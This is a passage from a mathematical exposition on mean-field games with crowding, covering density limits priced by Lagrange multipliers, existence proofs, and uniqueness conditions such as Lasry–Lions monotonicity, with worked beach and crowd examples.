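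To see this with the two beaches, suppose each has room for 60% of the people, and each person incurs a cost of (share/0.6)ᵏ, where share is the fraction of people on their beach. Reaching beach B still costs 1.

| k | Share at A | Crowding cost at A | Crowding cost at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 60.1% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
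| Hard limit | 60% | 1 | 0 |

The crowding cost at A becomes the price, and the crowding cost at B, which has spare room, disappears. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove the corresponding result for games over time. If a sequence of ordinary crowding costs approaches a given cost below the density limit and infinity above it, a subsequence of the equilibria approaches a solution of the game with a price.

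Strict congestion usually rules out a potential, but a hard limit on density does not. If there is no other crowding cost, Benamou and colleagues obtain the equilibrium by minimising the population's total movement and final costs, subject to the density limit. The price is the Lagrange multiplier on that limit.

### Prices over time

In a game over time, the price depends on both place and moment. An agent moving along a path x(t) pays p(t, x(t)) at each instant, on top of its other costs. There may also be a separate price P at the final time T, for ending up in a popular place. The forward equation is the same as without a limit, and the backward equation becomes

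−∂u/∂t + ½|∇u|² = V(x) + p, with u(T, x) = Ψ(x) + P(x),

with p and P both zero wherever the density is below 1.

The price at the final time T can be positive even when the price is zero at all earlier times. Suppose that a crowd of total size 1 stands in front of a stage and fills the strip from 0 to 1 at the maximum density. The only cost, apart from effort, is the distance x from the stage at time T, so without a price everyone would press forward. In equilibrium the final price is P(x) = 1 − x, which makes a place at the front cost 1 and one at the back cost nothing. Everyone's total cost is then 1, and nobody gains by moving.

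This is typical of games in which no place is better than another before T. *New estimates on the regularity of the pressure* (Lavenant and Santambrogio, 2018) shows that, at any moment before T, the root-mean-square slope of the price over the whole space is no greater than that of V. If V is constant, the price is therefore constant across space, and since it is zero wherever there is room, it is zero everywhere. People heading for a popular spot then face a positive price only on arrival.

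Lavenant and Santambrogio assume that the space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points stays inside it, and they don't know how to prove the result without this assumption. Convexity prevents the walls from causing congestion. A hall with a narrow door isn't convex, and we should expect a price at the door even if V is constant. Unfortunately, density limits are most likely to bind at doors and in corridors.

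They need such estimates because without them the price could be concentrated on very small sets. An agent's path is itself a very small set, so the total price along it might have no definite value. When movement costs are quadratic and V and Ψ are smooth enough, they prove that the price before T and the final price are both bounded. Every path then has a well-defined cost, so equilibrium routes can be compared with any alternative.

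Santambrogio's original proposal instead treated the pressure as a physical force, with an agent's velocity equal to its effort minus the slope of the pressure. In his example, which resembles the crowd at the stage, everybody pushes towards a better position and the pressure cancels the push. Nobody moves, but the effort still adds to everyone's cost. This seems closer to a real crowd than a set of prices does. However, he proved no general results about the system, and in 2016 Benamou and colleagues reported that it was still unsolved. Cardaliaguet and colleagues warn that their own model differs from it significantly.

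The price model also doesn't specify what form the price takes, and no authority has to set it. At beach A it could be a parking fee of 1, or a queue that is as unpleasant as the trip to B. If a lottery allocated the places at A instead, the split would still be 60–40, but the winners would bear no cost and the rest would bear a cost of 1. The model gets the costs right only if people have to give up money, time or effort for a place in a full location.

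### Choosing between the three

The choice depends mostly on how the crowd affects people. The model needs a cost of presence, g(m), if the crowd bothers people who stay put, and a cost of movement if it hinders people who are moving. A hard limit suits places with a known capacity, such as a car park or a lift, where the crowd matters little until they are full.

A cost of presence is the easiest to work with. With a hard limit, the equilibrium still minimises a single function, but the price becomes an extra unknown. With a cost of movement, there is usually no such function, so this cost is worth adding only if speeds matter to the question. They matter for evacuation times, but much less for where people put their towels. If the capacity is only approximate, a cost such as (m/m̄)¹⁰, where m̄ is the capacity, is often better than a hard limit. It lets the density go slightly over capacity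 and avoids the extra unknown.

The costs can also be combined, but then speed data alone can't separate them. Take the walker again, with a presence cost of m and a movement cost of ½ms². Crossing the stretch at speed s costs her m(½s + 1/s), which is lowest at s = √2 whatever the density. A denser crowd gives her more reason to hurry but also makes hurrying harder, and the two effects cancel. A modeller who looked only at her speed would conclude that the crowd didn't affect her. Measuring the presence cost also requires data on where people choose to stop.

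## Showing that an equilibrium exists

The two-beach game had no equilibrium when beach A had room for only 60% of the population and full places had no price, so even a model that looks sensible can have no solution. It helps to check for an equilibrium before computing anything, because a program run on a game without one still returns numbers, and its failure to converge looks much like a bug. Which existence proof works depends mostly on whether agents' movements are noisy, whether the crowding cost is local, and whether density affects the cost of moving.

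### Guesses that reproduce themselves

An equilibrium is a fixed point of the map from the density agents expect to the density their best responses produce, meaning a density that the map leaves unchanged. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set of finite dimension to itself has a fixed point. With two beaches, the set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the theorem amounts to the fact that an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal.

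But the best response on the two beaches is not continuous. If people expect less than three quarters of the town at A, everyone goes to A, and if they expect more, everyone goes to B. At exactly three quarters they are indifferent, and any split is a best response. Kakutani's theorem allows for such ties by letting the map return a set of responses, provided that each set is convex and the graph includes all its limit points. Here the graph is a step whose two halves are joined by a vertical line at 3/4, and the diagonal crosses that line at the equilibrium. With the 60% limit the graph also drops from 1 to 0, but nobody is indifferent at the drop. The vertical line is missing and the diagonal passes through the gap, but adding a price restores the line.

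Neither theorem requires people to dislike crowds. If the crowding cost is −2m, so that people prefer crowds, costs still change continuously with the shares and Kakutani's conditions still hold.

In continuous time, the guess is a path for the density, which no finite list of numbers can describe. Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to this case, but it requires the responses to lie in a compact set, in which every infinite sequence has a convergent subsequence. Guéant proves existence on a graph this way. For example, suppose that final costs lie between 0 and 5, that staying put costs between 0 and 2 per minute, and that the game lasts ten minutes. Whatever the guess, the remaining cost u then lies between 0 and 25, so no move can save more than 25. If moving from i to j at rate λ costs ½(mᵢ + mⱼ + 1)λ² per minute, nobody chooses a rate above 25. This limits how fast the shares can change,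 and the limit is the same for every guess. Paths that obey such a limit form a compact set. Since the response also depends continuously on the guess, a fixed point exists.

Guéant's theorem requires costs that are continuous in the shares. The movement cost must also be strictly convex in the rates, so that there is only one best choice, and must eventually outgrow any multiple of the rate, however the population is spread. The 1 in the formula, like μ in the congestion cost, ensures this last condition holds. The theorem therefore shows that an equilibrium exists in models with finitely many rooms or districts for almost any form of crowding, including attraction.

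### What noise and averaging contribute

In continuous space, a crowd can form finer and finer patterns. Suppose the density along a beach of length 1 is 1 + sin(2πkx). As k grows, the dense and empty strips get narrower, and the number of people in any fixed stretch approaches what it would be under an even spread. But if the crowding cost at density m is m², its average along the beach is 1.5 for every k, compared with 1 for the even spread. The fixed-point argument fails because the crowds converge to the even spread but their costs do not converge to its cost.

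A neighbourhood average solves this, because the strips cancel within each neighbourhood and the perceived density tends to 1 everywhere. Santambrogio adds that a smooth kernel keeps the value function regular enough for the forward equation to have a single solution, and that a small change in the guess changes this solution only slightly. Noise helps by erasing the strips themselves. If nobody steers, a pattern with k waves fades at the rate ν(2πk)², which for ν = 0.01 is about 0.4 per unit of time for one wave and 39 for ten.

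When the movement cost is quadratic, noise also simplifies the backward equation, because the substitution w = e^(−u/(2ν)) makes it linear. Neither remedy is available when the cost is local and there is no noise, which is the natural model of a crowd whose members know where they are going and mind only the people right beside them.

### Minimising an energy

For a local, increasing g without noise, the usual approach is to find one function of the whole crowd's behaviour that equilibria minimise. Let G be the antiderivative of g, with G(0) = 0. Among all ways of moving the crowd from its starting density m₀, choose the density m and velocity v that minimise the energy

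∫₀ᵀ∫ (½m|v|² + Vm + G(m)) dx dt + ∫ Ψ m(T) dx,

subject to ∂m/∂t + ∇·(mv) = 0, which keeps the number of people constant.

The two beaches involve no movement and no time, so only Vm + G(m) remains, summed over the two places. With g = 2m, G is m², and the energy is a² + (1 − a) + (1 − a)², the function already shown to be lowest at the equilibrium, a = 3/4. Its second derivative is 4, so it has no other low point. (The energy is not the population's total cost, since people at A bear 2a² between them and not a².)

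Over time, the kinetic term ½m|v|² causes a difficulty, because it is not convex in m and v. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Consider a place with density 2 where everyone stands still, and the same place empty but with a velocity of 4 assigned to it. Both have zero kinetic cost, but averaging the densities and velocities gives density 1 moving at speed 2, which costs 2. The remedy is to describe movement by the flow w = mv. Both situations have zero flow, so their average is density 1 standing still, at no cost. In these variables the kinetic term is

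|w|²/(2m) = max over b of (b·w − ½|b|²m).

Each expression in the brackets is linear in m and w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The conservation law also becomes linear, and G is convex because g is increasing.

Fine patterns are not a problem when the crowding energy is convex, because smoothing them out does not raise the energy. With g = m², for example, the striped beach has a crowding energy of 0.83, while the even spread has 0.33. So if a sequence of crowds approaches the lowest possible energy, its limit has an energy at least as low. Santambrogio proves that a minimiser exists on a bounded space if V and Ψ are continuous and g grows without limit, which covers the linear, power and logarithmic costs.

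To see that the minimiser is an equilibrium, attach a multiplier u(t, x) to the conservation law, much as λ goes with the condition that shares add up to one. After integration by parts, each place and moment contributes

½m|v|² + m v·∇u + m(V + ∂u/∂t) + G(m).

The best v is −∇u, which turns the conservation law into the forward equation. Substituting it and setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

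−∂u/∂t + ½|∇u|² = V + g(m)

wherever there are people, which is the backward equation. In empty places the left side may be smaller than the right, just as an empty stretch of beach may cost more than λ. At time T, u equals Ψ wherever people end up. The multiplier is the value function.

### When people want company

If g decreases with density, G is no longer convex. On the two beaches with a crowding cost of −2m, the energy is −a² + (1 − a) − (1 − a)², which peaks at a = 1/4 and falls towards both ends. It still has a minimum because a must lie between 0 and 1. In continuous space, a crowd can always become denser, and the energy may have no lower bound.

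Suppose the crowding cost is −σmᵅ in N dimensions and agents' movements are noisy. To stay together, agents must keep steering inwards against the noise. Halving the width of the crowd multiplies the cost of this steering by 4 and the benefit of company by 2^(Nα). If α is above 2/N, the benefit grows faster, so no crowd has the lowest energy. This threshold is 2 on a line and 1 on a plane.

An equilibrium may still exist, since equilibria need not be minimisers. Cirant and Ghilli (2020), in *Existence and non-existence for time-dependent mean field games with strong aggregation*, study exponents α of at least 2/N. They prove that a smooth equilibrium exists if σ is small enough and, in three or more dimensions, α is also below 2/(N − 2). For larger σ, equilibria are known to exist only for short horizons, and there may be none for long horizons.

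Their condition is easy to evaluate for a crowd that starts in a bell-shaped distribution on a plane, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a crowding cost of −σm, ν = 1 and no preferred places. If σ = 16π (about 50), people at the centre start with a crowding cost of −8, and no smooth equilibrium exists for any horizon longer than 2. The proof tracks the crowd's mean squared distance from the centre and shows that it would have to become negative in a long enough game.

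Long-run games behave similarly. Cirant (2016), in *Stationary focusing Mean Field Games*, finds two thresholds, α = 2/3 and α = 2 for quadratic movement costs in three dimensions. Below 2/3 an equilibrium with bounded density always exists, and between 2/3 and 2 one exists if the attraction is weak enough. Above 2, there is no regular equilibrium on an unbounded space without preferred places. Cirant proves existence by replacing the local density with an average over a small neighbourhood, applying Schauder's theorem, and then showing that the density stays bounded as the neighbourhood shrinks.

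Above the threshold that last step can fail, so when modelling people who like company it is better to keep the neighbourhood at a realistic width. The perceived density then cannot exceed the peak of the kernel, which limits the attraction.

### Weak solutions for strict congestion

When density raises the cost of moving, there is usually no energy to minimise. Achdou and Porretta use fixed points instead, and settle for a weak solution, which satisfies the equations on average and need not be smooth. To state the forward equation in this sense, multiply it by any smooth function φ(t, x) that is zero near time T, and integrate by parts:

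∫∫ m(−∂φ/∂t − νΔφ − v·∇φ) dx dt = ∫ m₀ φ(0, x) dx.

All the derivatives now fall on φ, so m may have jumps and kinks. If φ is a smooth bump over one corner of a square, the equation requires the number of people there to be consistent with the flows in and out.

Their theorem covers noisy movement on a space that wraps around at its edges, so that there are no walls. With H = |∇u|^β/(β(m + μ)^α) and μ above zero, a weak solution exists for any time horizon T under these conditions:

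- β is above 1 and at most 2.
- α is above 0 and at most 4(β − 1)/β, which is 2 when β = 2 and 4/3 when β = 1.5.
- The crowding cost F(t, x, m) lies between c f(m) − C and f(m)/c + C, where c and C are positive constants, f never decreases and m f(m) is convex.
- The final cost satisfies a bound of the same kind and never falls as density rises.
- The starting density is continuous.

The third condition lets the crowding cost dip. A bar that is dull when nearly empty qualifies, as long as its cost eventually rises with the crowd. (A second half of the theorem gives uniqueness under a stricter condition.)

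Achdou and Porretta start with an easier game, capping the density inside H and smoothing the crowding costs. By Schauder's theorem, this game has an equilibrium. They then multiply the backward equation by m and the forward equation by u, and subtract. This gives an identity between total costs, which they use to bound the total movement and crowding costs independently of the cap and the amount of smoothing. These bounds let a subsequence of the equilibria converge as the game approaches the original one.

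A solution still exists when μ = 0, although α must now be strictly below 2 if β = 2. This solution carries less information because the backward equation becomes an inequality, with the left side at most equal to the right. To compensate, Achdou and Porretta require the average of u over the starting crowd to equal the average cost people actually incur. The value function u is then correct for the population as a whole, though the equation no longer determines it at each point.

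Some long-run games with noise have smooth solutions in which the density m is positive everywhere. Gomes and Mitake (2014), in *Existence for stationary mean field games with quadratic Hamiltonians with congestion*, prove this for β = 2, μ = 0 and α between 0 and 1, in any number of dimensions. They divide both equations by powers of m, which cancels the most troublesome terms and gives a positive lower bound on m. Then they gradually change a simple game with a known solution into the game they want to solve, showing that a solution exists at every stage.

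The cancellation depends on the quadratic form. Evangelista and Gomes (2016), in *On the existence of solutions for stationary mean-field games with congestion*, prove existence without the cancellation but need a movement cost that rises steeply with speed. For example, if the cost is proportional to density, it must grow faster than the fourth power of speed, and the space can have at most five dimensions.

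### Corners and empty places

Without noise, smooth solutions can fail even in very simple games. One is the long-run game of Evangelista and colleagues, whose equilibrium density is 1 − V(x) as long as V stays below 1. Its forward equation is ∇·(m^(1−α)∇u) = 0, and multiplying this by u and integrating over the space gives

∫ m^(1−α)|∇u|² dx = 0.

If the density is positive everywhere, u must therefore be constant, so the density can only be 1 − V(x). If V exceeds 1 anywhere, no smooth solution with positive density exists.

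On a circular path of length 1 with V(x) = 2cos(2πx), the candidate is negative on a third of the path. The equal-cost condition instead gives the density max(λ − V(x), 0), with λ about 0.66. This density is zero on 39% of the path and has a corner at each end of the empty stretch. The empty stretch is longer than a third of the path because setting the negative values to zero leaves too many people, so λ has to fall.

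A preferred direction of travel changes this. Evangelista and colleagues show that with α = 1 the value function is again constant, but people now move at a speed inversely proportional to the density. The same number of people therefore pass every point per unit of time, so no place can be empty. A crowding cost can also prevent empty places. *Singular mean-field games* (Cirant, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) studies the cost −m^(−α), which makes nearly empty places very attractive. People spread out so much that no nearly empty places remain, and the solutions are smooth.

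### Stationary games as one increasing function

For stationary games without noise, another method treats the two equations as a single operator A. It takes a density and a value function and returns the amount by which each equation fails, so an equilibrium is a pair x = (m, u) with A(x) = 0. The operator is monotone if

⟨A(x) − A(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0

for any two pairs x and y, where the brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and summing over space. For a single number, this means that A is a nondecreasing function. If such a function is continuous, negative far to the left and positive far to the right, it must be zero somewhere, and the theory of monotone operators extends this fact to whole functions. Unlike the fixed-point theorems, this method excludes attraction, because A is monotone only if the cost of being in a place never falls as its density rises.

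The operator of a mean-field game does not grow as the argument requires. Older proofs dealt with this by adding a term with many derivatives. *Solving Mean-Field Games with Monotonicity Methods in Banach Spaces* adds a milder term, solves the modified game, and lets the term shrink to zero. With singular congestion, the method works if the Hamiltonian contains the density raised to the power −τ, with τ between 0 and 1. The resulting density and value function satisfy the forward equation when it is integrated against test functions. They satisfy the backward equation at almost every point where the density is positive, and an inequality elsewhere.

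When little is known about how the Hamiltonian grows, the method gives a weaker kind of solution. If a nondecreasing function f is zero at x*, then f(y)(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y. The weaker definition calls x* a solution whenever this inequality holds for every y. It doesn't use the value of f at x*. For example, if f is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, then 0 is a solution in this sense, although f is never zero. In a game, a density and value function can satisfy the corresponding inequality for every smooth pair even if they are too rough to put into the equations.

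Authors who use this method call such a pair a "weak solution" and use "strong" for what most of the literature calls weak, so their theorems are easy to misread.

Ferreira, Gomes and Voskanyan (2025), in *Weak-strong uniqueness for solutions to mean-field games*, prove for stationary games without noise that if a strong solution, as they define it, exists and its density stays above some positive number, any pair that passes the test must equal it. Ferreira, Gomes and Majrashi (2026), in *Weak-strong uniqueness for second-order mean-field games*, extend this to games with noise, both stationary and time-dependent. Both results need further conditions on the Hamiltonian and the solutions. The idea is to apply the inequality at points just either side of the strong solution x. The expression is zero at x and never negative nearby, so its derivative at x must be zero. If A is strictly increasing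 around x, the pair must then equal x.

The positive lower bound is a mild requirement when there is noise, because noise keeps moving people into empty places. Without noise, the requirement excludes games like the one on the circular path, and the value function may not be unique where nobody is present.

### From a density to people's paths

A weak solution predicts how many people will be in each part of the space, which is often all a modeller needs. It does not by itself show that each person's route is the best available, because a local density has no definite value along a single path.

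Santambrogio settles this for games without noise that have an energy. The minimiser can be written as a distribution over paths, and no other such distribution with finite energy has a lower total cost given the density that the crowd creates. To extend this to individual paths, he first defines the density at every point using averages over smaller and smaller balls. He then takes any group of agents, changes their routes by the same amount, and adds a small random shift so that they don't all land on the same thin set of points. The group cannot gain from this, and letting the random shift shrink to zero shows that almost every agent's path costs no more than any other path from the same starting point.

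"Almost every" means that agents who make up a zero share of the population may do worse. The result also assumes that the crowding cost has an upper bound and that G grows no faster than a power of the density. If the cost has no upper bound, a path can be compared only with alternatives that avoid extreme densities.

Achdou and Porretta's theorem concerns the two equations and has no such step. It establishes that the value function has a slope at almost every point, but it puts no upper limit on that slope. A modeller who simulates individual pedestrians by following the slope may therefore find a few of them moving at unrealistically high speeds. The modeller should check whether the highest speeds keep rising as the grid gets finer.

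## Checking that there is only one equilibrium

An existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there may be more. If there is exactly one, its density is the model's prediction, and a modeller can compare the crowd before and after a change, such as a cheaper bus to beach B. If there are several, a program may find different ones from different starting guesses, so part of the apparent effect of the bus may be a switch from one equilibrium to another.

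### Lasry–Lions monotonicity

The condition that most authors use comes from Lasry and Lions. Let F(x, m) be the cost of being at x when the density is m. The cost satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity if, for any two densities m₁ and m₂,

∫ (F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)) (m₁(x) − m₂(x)) dx ≥ 0.

With finitely many places, the integral is a sum. The condition means that when people move, costs rise in the places that gain people relative to the places that lose them, on average over the people who move.

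A local cost V(x) + g(m(x)) with g increasing satisfies the monotonicity condition. V is the same under both densities, m₁ and m₂, so it cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other. At each place, g(m₁) − g(m₂) has the same sign as m₁ − m₂, so the product of these differences is never negative. The linear, power and logarithmic costs therefore all satisfy the condition.

On the two beaches, with g = 2m, suppose the share at A changes from a′ to a. The cost at A rises by 2(a − a′) and the cost at B falls by the same amount, so the sum is

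2(a − a′)² + 2(a − a′)² = 4(a − a′)².

The 4 is also the second derivative of this game's energy. *A Monotone Operator Approach to Separable Mean-Field Games with Mixed Boundary Conditions* (Alharbi and Gomes, 2026) points out that when a game has an energy, monotone crowding costs correspond to a convex energy. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum. The monotonicity argument also works for games without an energy.

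For a game with a single decision, the argument takes three lines. Suppose m₁ and m₂ are both equilibria. Against the crowd m₁, everyone in m₁ already has the lowest available cost, so distributing people according to m₂ instead can't lower the average:

∫ F(x, m₁) m₁ dx ≤ ∫ F(x, m₁) m₂ dx, and likewise ∫ F(x, m₂) m₂ dx ≤ ∫ F(x, m₂) m₁ dx.

Adding the two inequalities shows that the Lasry–Lions integral is at most zero. Monotonicity makes it at least zero, so it is exactly zero. If the monotonicity is strict, the integral is zero only when the densities are equal, so m₁ = m₂.

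A crowding cost that is monotone but not strictly monotone can allow more than one equilibrium. For example, suppose two equally attractive beaches each have no crowding cost until more than 80% of the town is there. Every split from 20–80 to 80–20 is then an equilibrium.

Guo and Laurière state the result for games played over several periods. If the crowd doesn't affect how agents move, and rewards are strictly monotone in the share of agents in each state taking each action, any two equilibria have the same shares at all times. Their charge for sharing both a state and an action meets the monotonicity condition. A charge that depends only on the share of agents in a grid cell is not strictly monotone in this sense, because two crowds can fill the cells identically and move differently. The three-line argument still shows that the share in each cell is unique, but it doesn't show that the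 moves are.

### The proof for games over time

When people move continuously, the proof uses the two coupled equations. Take two smooth solutions, (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂), with the same starting density m₀ and the same final cost Ψ, and write δu = u₁ − u₂ and δm = m₁ − m₂. Subtracting one solution's equations from the other's gives

−∂δu/∂t − νΔδu + ½|∇u₁|² − ½|∇u₂|² = g(m₁) − g(m₂),

∂δm/∂t − νΔδm − ∇·(m₁∇u₁ − m₂∇u₂) = 0.

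Multiply the first equation by δm and the second by δu, integrate both over space, and subtract the first from the second. After integration by parts, the noise terms are equal and cancel. The two time derivatives combine into the derivative of a product, and the terms with slopes collect into a square:

d/dt ∫ δu δm dx = −∫ (g(m₁) − g(m₂)) δm dx − ½ ∫ (m₁ + m₂) |∇u₁ − ∇u₂|² dx.

Now integrate from time 0 to T. At time 0 the densities are equal, so δm = 0, and at time T the final costs are equal, so δu = 0. The left side therefore integrates to zero, which leaves

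∫∫ (g(m₁) − g(m₂))(m₁ − m₂) dx dt + ½ ∫∫ (m₁ + m₂) |∇u₁ − ∇u₂|² dx dt = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. If g is strictly increasing, the first term gives m₁ = m₂. The backward equations for u₁ and u₂ are then identical, so u₁ = u₂. The argument works for any horizon T and any amount of noise.

In economic terms, the second term is the total that the two populations would lose by swapping strategies, since an agent who moves at the other solution's velocity instead of her own best one loses ½|∇u₁ − ∇u₂|² per unit of time. This term can establish uniqueness even when g is flat over some range. If the solutions are smooth, the slopes must agree wherever there are people, so the two crowds, which start from the same density, move at the same velocities. Two people who start nearer to different beaches would no longer be indifferent between them, because moving takes effort.

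Ferreira, Gomes and Tada (2025), in *An introduction to monotonicity methods in mean-field games*, write the same identity for a long-run game with a general Hamiltonian. The square becomes two terms, each the gap between H and one of its tangents, and neither is negative because H is convex. *A Monotone–Operator Proof of Existence and Uniqueness* (2025) works through the algebra for a crowding cost equal to the density. If the final cost also depends on the crowd, the identity gains a third term,

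∫ (Ψ(x, m₁(T)) − Ψ(x, m₂(T)))(m₁(T) − m₂(T)) dx,

so the final cost must be monotone too.

In long-run games, the identity doesn't determine the value function where no agents are present, because the term containing the slopes is zero there whatever the slopes are. Ferreira and colleagues avoid this by studying a game in which agents leave at random and new ones arrive everywhere at a positive rate, so no place can stay empty.

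Noise can also supply the strictness that g lacks. *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (2026) considers long-run games in which agents discount the future at rate ρ. The identity then has an additional term,

ρν ∫ (log m₁ − log m₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx,

which is positive unless the densities are equal. Noise therefore acts like a logarithmic crowding cost with weight ρν, and a cost that is monotone but not strictly so still gives at most one long-run equilibrium.

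### Why mutual harm is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that a game has one equilibrium whenever people make each other worse off. Suppose that two places are equally attractive, but that a crowd at the other place hurts twice as much as a crowd at one's own. With a share a at A, the costs are

a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − a at A, and (1 − a) + 2a = 1 + a at B.

Every person harms everyone else, wherever they are, yet there are three equilibria. If everyone is at A, A costs 1 and B costs 2, so nobody leaves. The same holds, with the costs swapped, if everyone is at B. The third equilibrium is an even split, where both places cost 1.5. Moving people from B to A lowers the cost of A and raises the cost of B, and the Lasry–Lions sum for two distributions with shares a and a′ at A is −2(a − a′)².

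More generally, let p be the harm from people at one's own place and q the harm from people at the other. The sum is then 2(p − q)(a − a′)², so the cost is monotone when p is at least q. If p = q, both places always have the same cost and every split is an equilibrium. Uniqueness therefore depends on whether a crowd does more harm where it is than elsewhere.

The cost can be monotone even when the harms are not symmetric. Suppose that each crowd inflicts a harm of 1 on itself, and that people at B, which is upstream, inflict a harm of 1.5 on people at A, who do no harm to those at B. If a fraction a of people are at A, the cost is 1.5 − 0.5a at A and 1 − a at B. The harms within places add up to 2 and those between places to 1.5, so the cost is monotone, although people at A suffer more from B's crowd than from their own. The only equilibrium has everyone at B.

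A similar rule applies to games with two populations. *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (Bardi and Fischer, 2017) reports that the monotonicity conditions require both that agents are averse to crowding within their own population and that interactions within a population cost more than interactions between the two. Cyclists and pedestrians sharing a path could easily violate the second condition if each group minds the other more than itself.

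### Testing a neighbourhood average

A non-local crowding cost charges for the perceived density, ∫ K(x − y) m(y) dy. With δm = m₁ − m₂, the Lasry–Lions integral is

∬ K(x − y) δm(x) δm(y) dx dy.

A kernel that makes this non-negative for every δm is called positive definite. For a symmetric kernel on a line, averaging a density pattern cos(2πkx) over the neighbourhood multiplies the pattern by a number K̂(k), the kernel's Fourier transform. The kernel is positive definite exactly when K̂(k) is non-negative for every k.

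For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel with standard deviation s, K̂(k) = e^(−2π²s²k²), which is always positive. For a flat window that counts everyone within a distance r, K̂(k) = sin(2πkr)/(2πkr), which is negative for patterns with a wavelength between r and 2r. With the window of two metres on either side, the lowest value is −0.22, at a wavelength of about 2.8 metres. The window around a person at a crest of this pattern covers one crest and most of two troughs, while the window around a person in a trough covers most of two crests, so the person in the trough perceives more people.

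This flaw produces absurd equilibria. Suppose that people spread out evenly along a circular promenade 100 metres long, where no place is better than another. This is an equilibrium with a perceived density of 0.01 per metre. Suppose instead that they stand in 40 tight groups 2.5 metres apart. Each person has only their own group within two metres, which is 2.5% of the population, so they perceive a density of 0.025/4 = 0.00625. Halfway between groups, the perceived density is 0.0125 because two groups are within two metres. Every position has at least one group within two metres, so nobody can lower their perceived density by moving, and this is also an equilibrium. Rotating all the groups by half a metre gives another.

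There are several repairs. One is to use a Gaussian. Another is to add a local cost at least 0.22 times as strong as the windowed one, which raises every K̂(k) to zero or above. A third is to average twice. Let ρ(x) be the perceived density, and charge each person the average of g(ρ) over her own neighbourhood instead of g(ρ) at her position. For any symmetric kernel, the Lasry–Lions integral is then

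∫ (g(ρ₁) − g(ρ₂))(ρ₁ − ρ₂) dx,

which is non-negative whenever g is increasing. Without the second averaging, a non-linear cost such as ρ² need not be monotone even with a Gaussian kernel. The correction for the ends of a beach also changes the kernel, so a modeller should repeat the test after adding it.

### When crowds slow people down

If density raises the cost of moving, the Hamiltonian depends on m as well as on the slope p, and the separate terms of the proof merge into one:

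−(H(m₁, p₁) − H(m₂, p₂))(m₁ − m₂) + (m₁H_p(m₁, p₁) − m₂H_p(m₂, p₂))·(p₁ − p₂),

where H_p is the derivative of H with respect to the slope. The proof needs this to be non-negative. To check it, go from the second solution to the first along a straight line, changing the density by z and the slope by r in total. The expression is non-negative if, at every point along the way,

−(2/m) H_m z² + 2z H_mp·r + 2 r·H_pp r ≥ 0,

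where the subscripts denote derivatives. Lions's condition is that this holds for every z, r, m and p, or equivalently that the matrix with entries −(2/m)H_m, H_mp and 2H_pp is positive semidefinite. Setting r = 0 shows that H must never rise with density, a property that *Existence and Structure for First-Order Time-Dependent Mean-Field Games with Local Couplings* (2026) also uses for games without noise.

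In the quadratic case, H = |p|²/(2m^α) and the three derivatives are

H_m = −α|p|²/(2m^(α+1)), H_mp = −αp/m^(α+1), H_pp = 1/m^α.

Substitute them, multiply by m^α and write y = z/m. The condition becomes

α|p|²y² − 2αy p·r + 2|r|² ≥ 0.

The worst case is a change r in the same direction as p. With r = sp, the left side is |p|² times αy² − 2αys + 2s². This quadratic is nonnegative for all y and s exactly when (2α)² ≤ 4 · α · 2, or α ≤ 2. For α = 3, the condition fails at y = 1 and s = 1.5, where the quadratic equals 3 − 9 + 4.5 = −1.5.

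Above this limit, the flow of people falls as density rises, so a jam may persist, which could plausibly produce a second equilibrium. But Lions's condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, so a larger α doesn't prove that there are several equilibria.

With the constant μ in the cost, the same calculation gives α ≤ 2(1 + μ/m). This upper bound is 4 where the density m equals μ, and it falls toward 2 as the density grows. A model in which the density never exceeds μ could therefore use α up to 4.

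For a general exponent β, the condition becomes the bound already met in the existence theorem of Achdou and Porretta,

α ≤ 4(β − 1)/β.

The movement cost is proportional to density to the power γ, and the bound on this exponent is γ ≤ 4/β. If effort grows with the cube of speed (β = 1.5), the movement cost can grow at most like density to the power 8/3. If γ satisfies this bound, μ is above zero and crowding costs never fall with density, the weak solution is unique for any time horizon. The proof needs extra care because δm and δu may not be smooth enough to use as multipliers.

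### Moving between nodes

Guéant proves a corresponding result for games on graphs. Let qᵢₖ = uᵢ − uₖ be the remaining cost that a player saves by moving from node i to node k, and let Hᵢ be her best net gain from moving. The criterion has two parts. The running and final crowding costs must be strictly monotone, and for all shares m, savings q, and changes z in the shares and r in the savings,

Σᵢ [ −zᵢ Σⱼ (∂Hᵢ/∂mⱼ) zⱼ + mᵢ Σⱼ,ₖ (∂²Hᵢ/∂mⱼ∂qᵢₖ) zⱼ rᵢₖ + mᵢ Σₖ,ₗ (∂²Hᵢ/∂qᵢₖ∂qᵢₗ) rᵢₖ rᵢₗ ] ≥ 0.

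This is Lions's condition with sums over nodes. The sum over j lets the cost of a move depend on the crowd at any node.

Suppose leaving room i at rate λ costs ½mᵢ^α λ², so the cost depends only on the crowd in that room. If the room has one neighbour, then Hᵢ = q²/(2mᵢ^α), and the criterion again reduces to α ≤ 2.

The criterion is much harder to satisfy when the crowd at the destination matters, as with the earlier cost ½(mᵢ + mⱼ)λ². Suppose the share at j rises while the share at i stays the same, and nobody gains by leaving any node but i. Then the first term is zero, the middle term is proportional to r, and the last is proportional to r², so the sum is negative for a small r of the right sign. The same happens with any moving cost that depends on the crowd at the destination, as long as staying put is free.

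Such a game can fail the criterion and still have only one equilibrium. Guéant's proof only needs the sum of this expression and the crowding terms to be positive, so a strong enough crowding cost can compensate as long as the savings q stay bounded. *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian* (2026) uses this approach for games in which the crowd affects how agents move. It proves uniqueness over any horizon when costs are strongly monotone and the crowd's effect on the dynamics stays within an explicit limit.

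### A monotone game with more than one equilibrium

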